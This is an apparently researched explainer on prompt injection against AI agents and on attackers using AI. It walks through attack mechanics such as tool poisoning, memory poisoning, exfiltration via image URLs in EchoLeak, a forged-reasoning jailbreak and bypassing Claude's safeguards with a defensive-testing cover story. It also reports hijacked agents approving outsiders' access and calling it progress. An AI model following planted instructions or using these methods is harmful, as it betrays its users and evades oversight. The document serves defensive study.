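# Prompt injection and AI-run attacks: AI systems as both target and tool

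## What is prompt injection, and why do language models fall for it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a language model. The attacker writes text that the model reads, and the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. The attacker needs no password and no bug in the surrounding code, and a few sentences of ordinary English are often enough. When the attack got its name in 2022, the usual result was embarrassing output from a chatbot. It has become more serious because companies have since connected language models to mailboxes, browsers, company files and payment systems, and an attacker who directs the model can use those too.

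### An assistant that reads email

An assistant that handles a person's email, for example, is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what text should follow. The model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It predicts one token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats this to build an answer. The context window is the set of tokens the model can take into account at one time, and anything relevant to the task has to be in it.

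The context window usually starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. For an email assistant, these might specify how long a summary should be and when to ask before deleting anything. The user's request comes next, for example to summarize the unread messages. A language model cannot open a mailbox itself, so it writes a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. The software fetches the messages and pastes them into the context window below the user's request. The model then continues, making more tool calls if the task needs them.

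A language model that works through a task in steps like this is an agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds to the definition that an agent keeps track of its state over many turns and makes plans. A plain language model takes one input and returns one output, so a developer can at least check both. An agent may remember things from last month, run code, spend money and take messages from other agents. Chu argues that every design choice that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also gives an attacker more to attack.

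Now suppose that one of the unread messages comes from a stranger and contains instructions for the assistant to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) uses this example to explain the risk to the agent in the company's Atlas browser. The stranger's message is untrusted content, meaning anything the model reads that neither its developer nor its user wrote or vouched for. If the model follows the instructions, its next tool calls search for tax documents and forward them, and the software executes those calls just as it did the first one. The assistant is then a hijacked agent, meaning one that carries out an attacker's instructions with its owner's permissions.

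OpenAI also demonstrated an attack on a real agent. An automated attacker that the company had built for testing planted an email in a user's inbox containing an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply. OpenAI then used the exploit to train a more resistant version of the agent.

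### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The tax-document attack is an indirect injection, because the attacker placed the text in material that the model read for someone else. Such material can be a web page, an email, a file or the output of a tool. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a more ordinary example. A recruiter's software uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one applicant hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it for interview. The applicant needs no access to the recruiter's system beyond being able to send it a document.

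In a direct injection, the person using the model types the attack. For example, a customer might get a shopping chatbot to ignore the shop's instructions and recite its system prompt. The victim, if there is one, is the developer.

A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safety training forbids, such as explaining how to make a drug. People constantly confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, and Simon Willison, the software developer who popularized the term prompt injection, wrote a post to complain about it (Willison, 2024). Under his definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if the application's prompt combines trusted text from a developer with untrusted text from elsewhere. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters of the model itself, and it can happen with no application around the model.

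Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two catalogues that security teams use to classify attacks, both file jailbreaking under prompt injection. The two do overlap. A user who imitates the developer's voice to get forbidden content out of a chatbot has carried out both a direct injection and a jailbreak. But the distinction is useful in practice because safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and an injected instruction can ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding an email. A model could refuse every request for a bomb recipe and still hand over the user's tax documents, because the problem with that instruction is who gave it.

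### Where the name came from

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, the OpenAI model that developers were then paying to use in their products. He asked it to translate a sentence from English to French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt. When he added a long warning before the sentence that it might contain tricks and that the model must not follow them, GPT-3 printed the taunt again.

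The next day, Willison (2022) called the trick "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and explained why it was a practical problem. Companies were building products by adding a customer's text to the end of a prewritten prompt, so any customer could do what Goodside had done. Within days, strangers did it to a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work. They got it to recite its own instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. Willison (2025) credits the term, which is usually attributed to him, to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had asked about "a prompt-injection attack" on GPT-3 services four months before Willison used the term.

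The first systematic tests came in November. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) introduced a framework for composing such attacks and showed that simple handwritten inputs could misdirect GPT-3. It distinguished two aims. In goal hijacking, as described in the *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), the attacker tries to make the model print a chosen phrase instead of doing its job. In prompt leaking, the attacker tries to obtain the system prompt. The more capable models in the test were easier to attack, according to a summary of the paper by the company AE Studio. This may have been because they were better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

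In all of this the attacker and the user were the same person. In *Not what you've signed up for*, published in February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is someone else. They tested it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4 chatbot, which could read whatever page its user had open in the browser. Instructions on the page worked even when the user couldn't see them. The group also described most of the attacks that have worried people since: emails that take over an email assistant, text planted in code libraries that corrupts a programming assistant's suggestions, and messages that spread like a computer worm by instructing an assistant to send copies to others. They noticed that an attacker need not script the details, because a model given only a goal might work out the steps.

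### Why the model obeys

Before the email assistant's model runs, the software joins the system prompt, the user's request, the stranger's message and the model's own earlier output into one sequence of tokens. The model has no separate input for commands. At every point in the sequence, it predicts which token is likely to come next given everything before it, so a sentence in an email can shift that prediction as much as a sentence from the user can.

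Developers use special tokens to mark where the user's turn, a tool's output and the model's own answer begin. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how these role markers came about. Early models simply continued whatever text they got, so they might follow the question "What is 1+1?" with another question. Users found that they could get an answer by writing the prompt as a script, with a line for the user and an empty line for the assistant. Developers later turned this layout into formal markers, which software inserts and outsiders cannot normally type. They also trained models to follow a ranking in which the system prompt outranks the user, and tool output should be treated as information, never as instructions.

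The markers are tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the text, and nothing built into the model stops text after a tool marker from acting as an instruction. Whether it does depends on what the model learned in training, which Ye and colleagues set out to measure.

The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They took ordinary web text, wrapped identical passages in each of five role markers, and trained the probe to tell the roles apart. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only from the markers' effect on the activations. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening in which the model had written out some private reasoning before it answered. With the right markers in place, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning. With all markers removed,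 the figure was 83%. When the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user markers, which should have made all of it register as user text, the figure was 85% again. Text that sounded like reasoning registered as reasoning, and the markers made almost no difference.

A second test corresponds to the email case. The group took 200 real conversations and put the users' words inside tool markers, where a command hidden in a web page would appear. In four open-weight models (models whose parameters are public, so researchers can look inside), the probability that the words were user text stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability that they were tool output never exceeded 20%.

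This internal confusion is correlated with successful hijackings. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file while it summarised a web page, the attacks used the same command with different text around it. The success rate rose from 2% when the probe rated the command least like user text to 70% when it rated the command most like user text. The framings that raised the rating most simply claimed that what followed came from the user.

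Ye and colleagues also built an attack that puts a forged passage of the model's own reasoning in the user's message. The forgery worked in about 60% of attempts against OpenAI models from 2025 that had refused nearly all of a standard set of 313 harmful requests. Absurd reasons for complying, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones. Style had a much larger effect. When another model reworded the forgeries to remove phrases typical of the target's reasoning but kept the argument, success fell from 61% of attempts to 10%.

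The rewording experiment is the best evidence that style is a cause of the failure and not just a symptom, though rewording a passage may change more than its style. The probes ran on four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. For the closed commercial models, the group could see only that the attack worked, so it is a reasonable inference that the same explanation applies to them.

Models have learned to ignore many injections. In the file-upload experiment, a plain fake command from the user fooled most of the models in 2% of attempts or fewer. Ye and colleagues argue that the models have memorised familiar attack patterns, and that they fail on unfamiliar ones because they could never reliably tell who was speaking. They call the result "a perpetual whack-a-mole game", a phrase Willison (2026) highlighted.

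Users also want models to act on instructions found in text, and better markers would not remove this difficulty. Someone who tells an assistant to answer a colleague's email and send whatever she needs is asking it to follow instructions in that email. A programming agent that refused to follow the installation steps in a file because its owner had not written them would be safe but nearly useless. OpenAI advises Atlas users against broad requests to review their mail and take "whatever action is needed", because that much latitude makes it easier for planted text to take effect. The advice is sensible, but following it means giving up part of what people wanted an assistant for. Making a model more suspicious has a similar drawback. Ye and colleagues observe that a model that guards against theft by distrusting requests to upload files must also distrust the user's own requests, so the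 model's judgement, rather than the user's authority, decides what happens.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an attack programmers have known about for decades. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website that looks up customers by name may build its query by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a line of SQL. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then end the developer's command and start another, which might delete the whole table.

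Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The developer writes the query with a blank for the visitor's input, then sends the query and the input to the database separately. The database never treats the input as a command, so if a visitor types an order to delete a table into the name field, the database handles it as a name.

In September 2022 Willison hoped for something similar from GPT-3, with one input for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already had a model with separate fields for the two, but injections in the data field still worked. Separate fields do little good if their contents end up in the same stream of tokens. Four days after coining the name, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April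 2023 he had added a note to his first post saying that parameterised prompts looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, thinks the analogy with SQL injection has become dangerous because it leads security people to expect a proper fix that they only have to apply. In SQL, an instruction is something the database engine does and data is something it stores or uses in a query, so engineers can enforce a difference that already exists. In a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Detecting attacks, training models to prefer real instructions and labelling the data are all attempts to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated the way SQL injection can be.

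He instead compares prompt injection to an older class of flaw that security engineers call the confused deputy. The deputy is a program with more privileges than the people who deal with it, and it is confused when one of them gets it to use those privileges for their own ends. The email assistant fits this description because it can open the user's mailbox, and the stranger, who cannot, can write to it. In ordinary software, an engineer can repair a confused deputy, for instance by making the program check on whose behalf it is acting. A language model has no dependable way to make that check, so David C calls it "inherently confusable". He advises organisations to treat injection as a standing risk, use controls outside the model to limit what the model can do when an injection succeeds, and avoid uses where the remaining risk would be unacceptable to them.

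He also points to the history of SQL injection. Researchers described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, by which time much of the web ran on SQL and few sites were protected. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Developers are now putting language models into most kinds of application, but they have no equivalent of the parameterised query to protect against prompt injection.

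### Can resistance be good enough?

OpenAI accepts the premise but draws a more hopeful conclusion. In its Atlas post, it compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and says it is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Nobody has found a cure for fraud either, but people still run businesses and use banks because most of them have become hard enough to fool that the losses are tolerable. On this view, each round of finding attacks and training against them makes a model harder to attack. The company's stated goal is an agent that users could trust as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

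Critics object to comparing prompt injection with scams that target people. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* argues that people can learn to recognise a scam, whereas a product's maker is responsible for fixing its flaws, and that equating the two shifts responsibility onto users. The first point seems weak, because training a model against attacks is a kind of education, and OpenAI does a good deal of it. The second is stronger, since users are the ones who lose their documents.

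Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, makes two other objections. First, he would let a trusted friend use his logged-in browser because the friend would face consequences for abusing it, and an AI system faces none. Second, he says 99% is a failing grade in application security because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%. If an agent resists 99% of injection attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 attempts it is over 99%. A person would soon block a fraudster who kept calling, but an email assistant may read each message with no memory of the earlier ones.

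Even an imperfect defence can help, however, if the operator monitors for failed attempts. David C himself notes that attackers will probably have to refine their injections by trial and error, and that an operator who watches for failed tool calls may catch them. If attempts take effort and failures leave traces, the difference between blocking 99% and 99.99% of injections matters a great deal, even though neither figure is a guarantee.

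The two camps are closer than the headlines suggest. OpenAI does not promise a cure. The NCSC's argument shows that current models have nothing like a parameterised query, so no one can offer the assurance that database engineers can, but it does not show that a cure is impossible or how low the failure rate can go. Ye and colleagues still list as an open question how design and training might give a model a clean internal separation between roles. The camps differ over what to entrust to an agent in the meantime. Willison and the NCSC have the stronger case for now, at least for mailboxes and bank accounts, where one successful attack can do more harm than blocking all the others prevented.

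### Target, tool, and target turned into tool

Attackers target AI systems and also use AI systems of their own. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) covers both, describing AI as "a sophisticated engine for adversary operations" and "a high-value target". The group studies attackers for Google, and its evidence comes from break-ins its colleagues investigated and from misuse of Google's own models.

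When an AI system is the tool, the attacker controls it from the start. The attacker may have rented, jailbroken or downloaded it, and uses it to research victims, write malicious software or search programs for flaws. Google reports that criminals had a zero-day exploit, which is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not fixed. Google believes they developed it with an AI model, the first such case it knows of.

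When an AI system is the target, the attacker wants to corrupt someone else's system or gain access to what it can reach. Prompt injection is one way to do this, but in early 2026 Google's analysts mainly saw attackers tampering with the parts around the model, such as the code libraries that connect it to other services and the add-on "skills" that people download for their agents. They judged the leading models themselves to be highly resilient to direct compromise. Even so, the email assistant's model can be intact and still do what the stranger's message told it.

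In the remaining role, the attacker takes over the victim's own AI system and uses it against the victim, so the target becomes a tool. The assistant that forwards the tax documents is a small example. The attacker brought no AI, the victim was paying for the model, and the agent already had the password. On a larger scale, an attacker inside a company could use the company's internal models to find, collect and steal its sensitive files, or to scout the way further into its network. Google's analysts described this in May 2026 as something attackers could do.

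## How does a planted instruction do damage?

A planted instruction does no harm unless an agent with enough access reads and follows it. In the email assistant example, the stranger's attack has to succeed at five points before the user's tax documents leave the mailbox, and it can fail at any of them.

### From an email to a stolen document

The attacker first puts text where the agent will read it. With email, the attacker needs only the user's address. Spam filters and virus scanners offer little protection, because the message has no attachment and can look like ordinary business. The user could let the assistant read mail only from known contacts, which would stop a stranger's attack but make the assistant useless for dealing with new customers.

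The agent then has to retrieve the message. An assistant that summarises all unread mail will do so. Many workplace assistants instead use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the company's mail and files for passages related to the user's question and adds only those to the context window. To reach such an assistant, the attacker has to write a message that matches a question somebody will later ask. Excluding external mail from the search would stop the attack at this step.

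Next, the model has to follow the instruction, and safety training does little to prevent this. If a filter that scans incoming text recognises the instruction, it may remove it before the model reads it.

The surrounding software then has to carry out the model's tool call, and the user's account has to permit it. The request looks to the mail server like any other from a signed-in user. The assistant could not forward the documents if it had no permission to send mail, or if it had to ask the user to approve every outgoing message and the user read each one before deciding.

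Finally, the documents have to arrive somewhere the attacker can read them. Software that delivers only to approved recipients would prevent this. If the attacker wants to destroy a record rather than steal it, the change has to last. A mailbox that keeps deleted messages for a month limits the harm, because the owner can restore them.

A defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of its five steps, but attackers can often study a product beforehand and plan a way past each obstacle.

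### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduces the problem to three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can get an agent that has all three to fetch private data and send it out, but the theft fails if any one is missing. An email assistant usually has all three, because it can read private mail, receives text from strangers and can send messages.

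A way to send data out is the easiest of these to overlook. A web address can contain data, which whoever runs the server can read, so an agent can leak data by loading an image or showing the user a link to click. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes a less obvious route, in which an agent could leak data by posting a link in a private channel of the workplace chat program Slack, because automatic link previews fetch the linked page from outside the company.

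Willison lists 14 earlier cases of this kind of theft, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023, and reports that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. This makes sense because blocking images from unknown servers is more reliable than trying to stop a model from following text from an untrusted source. The model in a patched product may therefore follow planted instructions as readily as before. People who connect their own tools can also assemble the trifecta from parts that are harmless separately, and no vendor is in a position to notice.

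Willison offers the trifecta as a test for data theft, and it is a poor guide to other harms. Security engineers usually sort harms into breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and *Trust No AI* (2024) applies this scheme to prompt injection. The trifecta covers only confidentiality. An instruction to delete the user's inbox requires untrusted content and permission to delete, but no data has to leave the system. A false summary doesn't even require permission to act. An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV can succeed against a model with no tools, because the recruiter only has to believe the model's score.

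In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested a harm that falls between these. A browser agent had to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. A two-sentence note on the page said that an access review was holding up the work, and linked to the review. The agent followed the link, approved an outside program's access to the user's account, and reported this as progress. In a second scenario, the agent registered an outsider's web address to receive the account's billing events. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs. When the note was harmless, the agents did not attempt the action in any of 92 runs.

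No private data left during these runs, so a defence that monitored outgoing data for secrets would have found nothing. But an outsider with approved access can retrieve the data later without any agent. Hossen ran the test on a purpose-built server that didn't require a password or a second confirmation, though a real service might. Hossen also tested a defence at the service. Before the agent started, a list was made of what the user's task authorised, and the service checked each request against it. In all 70 runs with this check, the agents still attempted the action and the service blocked it.

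### Email: EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail and files. Aim Security found it in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) retraces the attack based on Aim's account.

Copilot had all three parts of the trifecta, but Microsoft had put safeguards around them, including a classifier that scanned incoming text for injections. The attacker's email got past the classifier because it was worded like a request to the human recipient. It also included an instruction not to mention the email in the answer, which hid the source from the victim. When an employee later asked Copilot about something sensitive, the software retrieved the email along with internal documents, and Copilot followed the email's instructions.

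Copilot could not send email, so the attack had it put the secret inside a web address in its answer. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The employee would have had to click a link, so the attack used an image, which the employee's program loads automatically. Images could load only from approved domains, but a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list would fetch outside pages on request, and it delivered the secret to the attacker's server.

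People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim did not have to open or click anything, although someone still had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. The prompt injection was the model following instructions planted in that email, while the gaps in the link filter and the list of approved domains were ordinary software flaws, which Microsoft fixed on its own servers in May 2025. The flaw became public on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

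*Trust No AI* records that in February 2024 a researcher found an email attack on the same product that EchoLeak later targeted. The earlier attack also gathered data from the inbox, and differed mainly in needing the user to click a link. That attack and Willison's list make it hard to accept Reddy and Gujral's claim that such attacks were largely theoretical before EchoLeak. ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, went further than EchoLeak because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the stolen data from there. A company that monitored its own computers might have seen no trace of the theft.

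### Tool descriptions

A model learns what a tool does from a description that the tool's maker wrote, which goes into the context window with everything else. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a user add a tool from almost anyone. A hostile maker can put instructions in the description. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this "tool poisoning".

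Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025) describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a legitimate WhatsApp tool and to a tool of their own that offered a fact of the day. The fact tool's description contained instructions for using the WhatsApp tool. When the user next sent a message, the agent sent it to the researchers' number instead, with the user's chat history attached.

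The agent never had to call the fact tool, so isolating that tool's code would not have helped. WhatsApp's encryption did not help either, because the agent could already read the messages and sent them out through WhatsApp.

The user had two chances to object. The first came when approving the fact tool, but the tool showed a harmless description then. It changed the description the second time it started, and the agent software did not notify the user. The second chance came when the software asked for permission to send the message. The request showed an unfamiliar phone number and a short greeting, but the user would have had to scroll sideways to see the chat history. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), published two weeks later, describes a variant in which the tool description instructs the agent to forward the whole conversation once a common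 phrase, such as "thank you", appears.

Invariant Labs also carried out an attack without a hostile tool, by sending the victim a WhatsApp message containing an injection. The agent leaked contacts, but the researchers found this attack harder. They suspect that training has taught models to give tool output less weight than tool descriptions. If so, a poisoned description is more likely to work than a poisoned email, and users have more reason to be careful about which tools they install than about who messages them.

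### Stored memory

Many assistants keep notes between conversations so users don't have to repeat their preferences. An injection that gets into these notes can outlast the conversation in which the assistant read it. In the SpAIware attack on ChatGPT, demonstrated in September 2024, a web page planted instructions in the assistant's memory, and ChatGPT then leaked data in later, unrelated conversations. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that this kind of memory is part of every conversation, whereas a poisoned email in a mailbox has an effect only when a search retrieves it.

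An attacker may not need a web page. Chu cites an attack called MINJA that planted false records in an agent's memory through queries alone, and 98.2% of attempts to plant them succeeded. The planted text also does not have to look like a command. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reported work by the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text on a web page became a stored "fact" that an agent relied on in unrelated tasks weeks later.

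The delay makes such an attack hard to investigate, because nothing bad happens when the agent reads the page, and the page is no longer in view by the time the agent misbehaves. Asking the user before saving anything to memory would help, though few users would question a plausible fact.

### Browser agents

A browser agent reads web pages and clicks on them in the user's own browser, often while the user is logged in to other sites. Browsers have long used the same-origin policy to prevent code on one site from reading another site's pages, but an agent that can read both sites provides a way around the policy.

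*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tested seven browser agents at the start of the year. In the attack, a malicious page contains an injection and displays part of another site. When the user asks for a summary, the agent reads both and enters the result in a form that goes to the attacker. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the full attack on ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode. For Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, they showed only that the agent had enough access for the attack to work if an injection succeeded. In July, *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) described what appears to be the same study as having found four browsers vulnerable. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents also frequently carry data from one site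 to another during normal use, without any attacker.

Several such reports appeared in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that had broken AI agents in about ten days and attributed all four attacks to the same flaw. But the best-known of the four, an attack on Claude for Chrome by the company Manifold Security, was not a prompt injection in the sense used here.

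Claude for Chrome is a browser extension, a small program added to the browser, with nine built-in tasks. Three of them read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. The extension started a task when the user clicked a button on Anthropic's website, but it did not check that a person had made the click. The Hacker News (2026) examined the code and confirmed that another extension able to run scripts on that site could forge the click. By default the user still had to approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode it ran silently. Manifold reported the flaw in May, and it had no patch as of 14 July.

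Manifold's label for this attack, indirect prompt injection, seems wrong. Manifold chose it because the attacker triggers a prompt, but the attacker wrote none of the text that the model read, and Claude followed instructions that Anthropic had written for exactly that task. The attack worked whichever Claude model the user selected, so a model with perfect resistance to injection would have been no safer. Manifold's proposed fix is one line of code that rejects forged clicks.

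An ordinary flaw can still make an injection possible. Until May 2026, a related flaw called ClaudeBleed let other extensions give Claude any text, and Anthropic responded by restricting them to the nine tasks. In September, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that rogue extensions could also manipulate other vendors' agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

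A better example of true injection in a browser is an attack on Atlas that the company Zenity disclosed in August. SecurityWeek reported that a single comment planted in a thread on X could take over an agent carrying out a harmless request, and that the cause was the product's design rather than a software bug. Across Atlas and Claude for Chrome, Zenity demonstrated account takeovers and unauthorised Amazon purchases. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers* reported that a malicious page got six browser agents to give up sensitive information in a test by the company LayerX, and that only OpenAI fixed the problem.

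### The promptware kill chain

These attacks differ in where they enter and how long they last. In January 2026, Brodt and colleagues, including the security writer Bruce Schneier, proposed that the attacks are best understood as a kind of malware, which they call promptware. Security teams often describe malware with a kill chain, a list of the stages an attack may pass through, to look for places to interrupt it. The kill chain for promptware has seven stages.

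| Stage | What happens | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the context window | The assistant reads the stranger's email |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model past its safety training or its developer's limits | Often unnecessary, since forwarding mail is allowed |
| Reconnaissance | The model finds out what data and tools are within reach | It looks through the folders |
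| Persistence | The instructions survive for later sessions | The email stays in the mailbox, or a note goes into memory |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | It checks a web page for orders |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other programs, agents or people | It emails the instructions to the user's contacts |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what they wanted | The tax documents leave |

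An attack can skip stages. Brodt and colleagues classified 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, and none went through more than five stages. None of the three from 2023 reached four stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then did. Only two used prompts alone for command and control. In one of them, the ChatGPT ZombAI demonstration of October 2024, the planted memory made ChatGPT repeatedly check the code-hosting site GitHub for new instructions.

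The rising counts are less alarming than they look. EchoLeak scores four stages partly because an email sitting in a mailbox counts as persistence, a standard that almost any email attack would meet. The sample was also selected from prominent cases, most of them demonstrations by researchers. The trend therefore reflects products' growing capabilities and what researchers thought to try, and it is weak evidence about what criminals were doing.

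The comparison with malware is useful mainly because it draws attention to what happens after the injection. After finding a malicious email, an investigator used to malware would check whether the agent had saved anything to memory, whether it was still fetching instructions, and what it had sent to other people. Someone else might delete the email and think the incident was over. The comparison fits detection less well, because a conventional malicious program does much the same thing each time it runs, while a planted prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and an attacker can reword it endlessly.

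### Replacing a task and altering it

In most of these attacks, the agent abandons the user's task or does something the user never asked for. Someone reviewing the agent's actions can at least notice that a request for a summary ended with an outgoing email. An attacker can also leave the task in place and change its result.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), published by Amazon researchers in November, calls this task tampering. In one example, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the user has told it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in their evidence. An agent that accepts the buyer's figure has read the right documents, used the right tool and issued a refund as the user asked, but for the wrong amount.

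The buyer can manipulate the agent without giving it an order. They can cite an invented policy that adds repair costs, say that the system cannot process a smaller sum, or state that the authorised total is $1,074.99. Zhang and colleagues therefore define indirect injection by authority, so that planted content is an attack if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no right to make. If the user had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, a false answer would be misinformation rather than injection, because the buyer is the proper source for their own reasons. This definition is broader than the usual one, which requires an instruction. It suits agents better because an overpayment does the same harm whether the agent followed an instruction or believed a false claim.

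The benchmark contains 90 cases, set in office work, software maintenance and an online marketplace. For each case, the researchers kept the harmful outcome fixed and varied the kind of false belief the planted text encouraged. They tested five models, all older than today's leading ones. A defence that looks for injections and removes them cut the success rate of text that openly stated the attacker's goal from 15.0% to 2.4%. Text that misstated the facts still succeeded 12.1% of the time, down from 18.6%. A defence that restricts which tools the agent may use, and with what inputs, made little difference overall, because the agent was supposed to issue a refund.

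Real attacks of this kind may be harder to resist than those in the benchmark, where every user request named the authoritative source. When the researchers examined two of the models closely, the agents cited that source in about 99% of the runs in which they openly resisted the planted text. Few people who ask an assistant to sort out a refund will think to name such a source.

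## How do attackers use AI systems to carry out attacks?

Attackers mostly use language models the way everyone else does, to look things up and debug code. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group still described this as attackers' most common use. An attacker might use a model to find out who works in a large company's finance department, then write a convincing email to one of those people. A person reads each answer and decides what to do with it.

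Between mid-2025 and late 2026, some attackers handed more of those decisions to a model. Their software began to run commands that a model had written, then let a model choose the next step, and finally went from a published patch to an attack without human supervision. Public information about these attacks comes from a few companies, each of which sees only part of the activity. A company that runs a model can see what its customers ask for. Investigators see what an attacker left behind after a break-in, and analysts sometimes obtain the malware or find a server that the attacker left unsecured.

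### Malware that queries a model

Ordinary malware runs commands that its developer wrote in advance. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described programs that get some of their commands from a language model while they run. One of them, PROMPTSTEAL, was the first that Google had seen in a live operation. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. The program posed as an image generator while sending requests in the background to an open-weight model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing and running models. The model returned commands for collecting information about the computer and copying documents. PROMPTSTEAL ran them without any check and sent the results to the attackers.

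The attackers left little to the model. They wrote the requests and chose which folders to search, and they could easily have written the commands too. Having a model write the commands likely gives antivirus software fewer fixed commands to look for. Google has good evidence of how the model was used, because the requests were in the malware itself.

A second, more ambitious program, PROMPTFLUX, prompted Google's Gemini model for new code that would evade antivirus software. One version was meant to rewrite itself every hour. But its developer had disabled the function that would have installed the new code, and Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a device.

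By May 2026, Google's analysts were describing malware that worked more like an agent. PROMPTSPY, an Android program that the security company ESET discovered, sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen. Gemini replies with where to tap or swipe, and the program carries out the gesture. In the first reports, PROMPTSPY did this only to keep itself running. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that a separate part of the program supplied the goal, so its operators could probably have given it other tasks. Malware like this depends on a model that someone else runs, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY.

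### The Claude Code espionage campaign

In the same month as Google's first report on such malware, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described attackers using Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, to break into organisations. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the agent automated 80 to 90% of the operation, from scouting the targets to preparing stolen data for removal. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed it with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

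People did the remaining 10 to 20%. According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the attackers got past Claude's safety features by presenting the work as defensive testing by a cybersecurity firm.

Anthropic runs Claude, so it was well placed to know what the model did. It was less able to know what the attackers did without Claude, so the true human share of the work may be larger. That share is also a poor measure of importance, because choosing whom to spy on and inventing the cover story may take only an afternoon, but the campaign couldn't happen without them. The figure of 30 counts every organisation the attackers tried to get into, including those where they failed.

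### A zero-day exploit that Google attributes to AI

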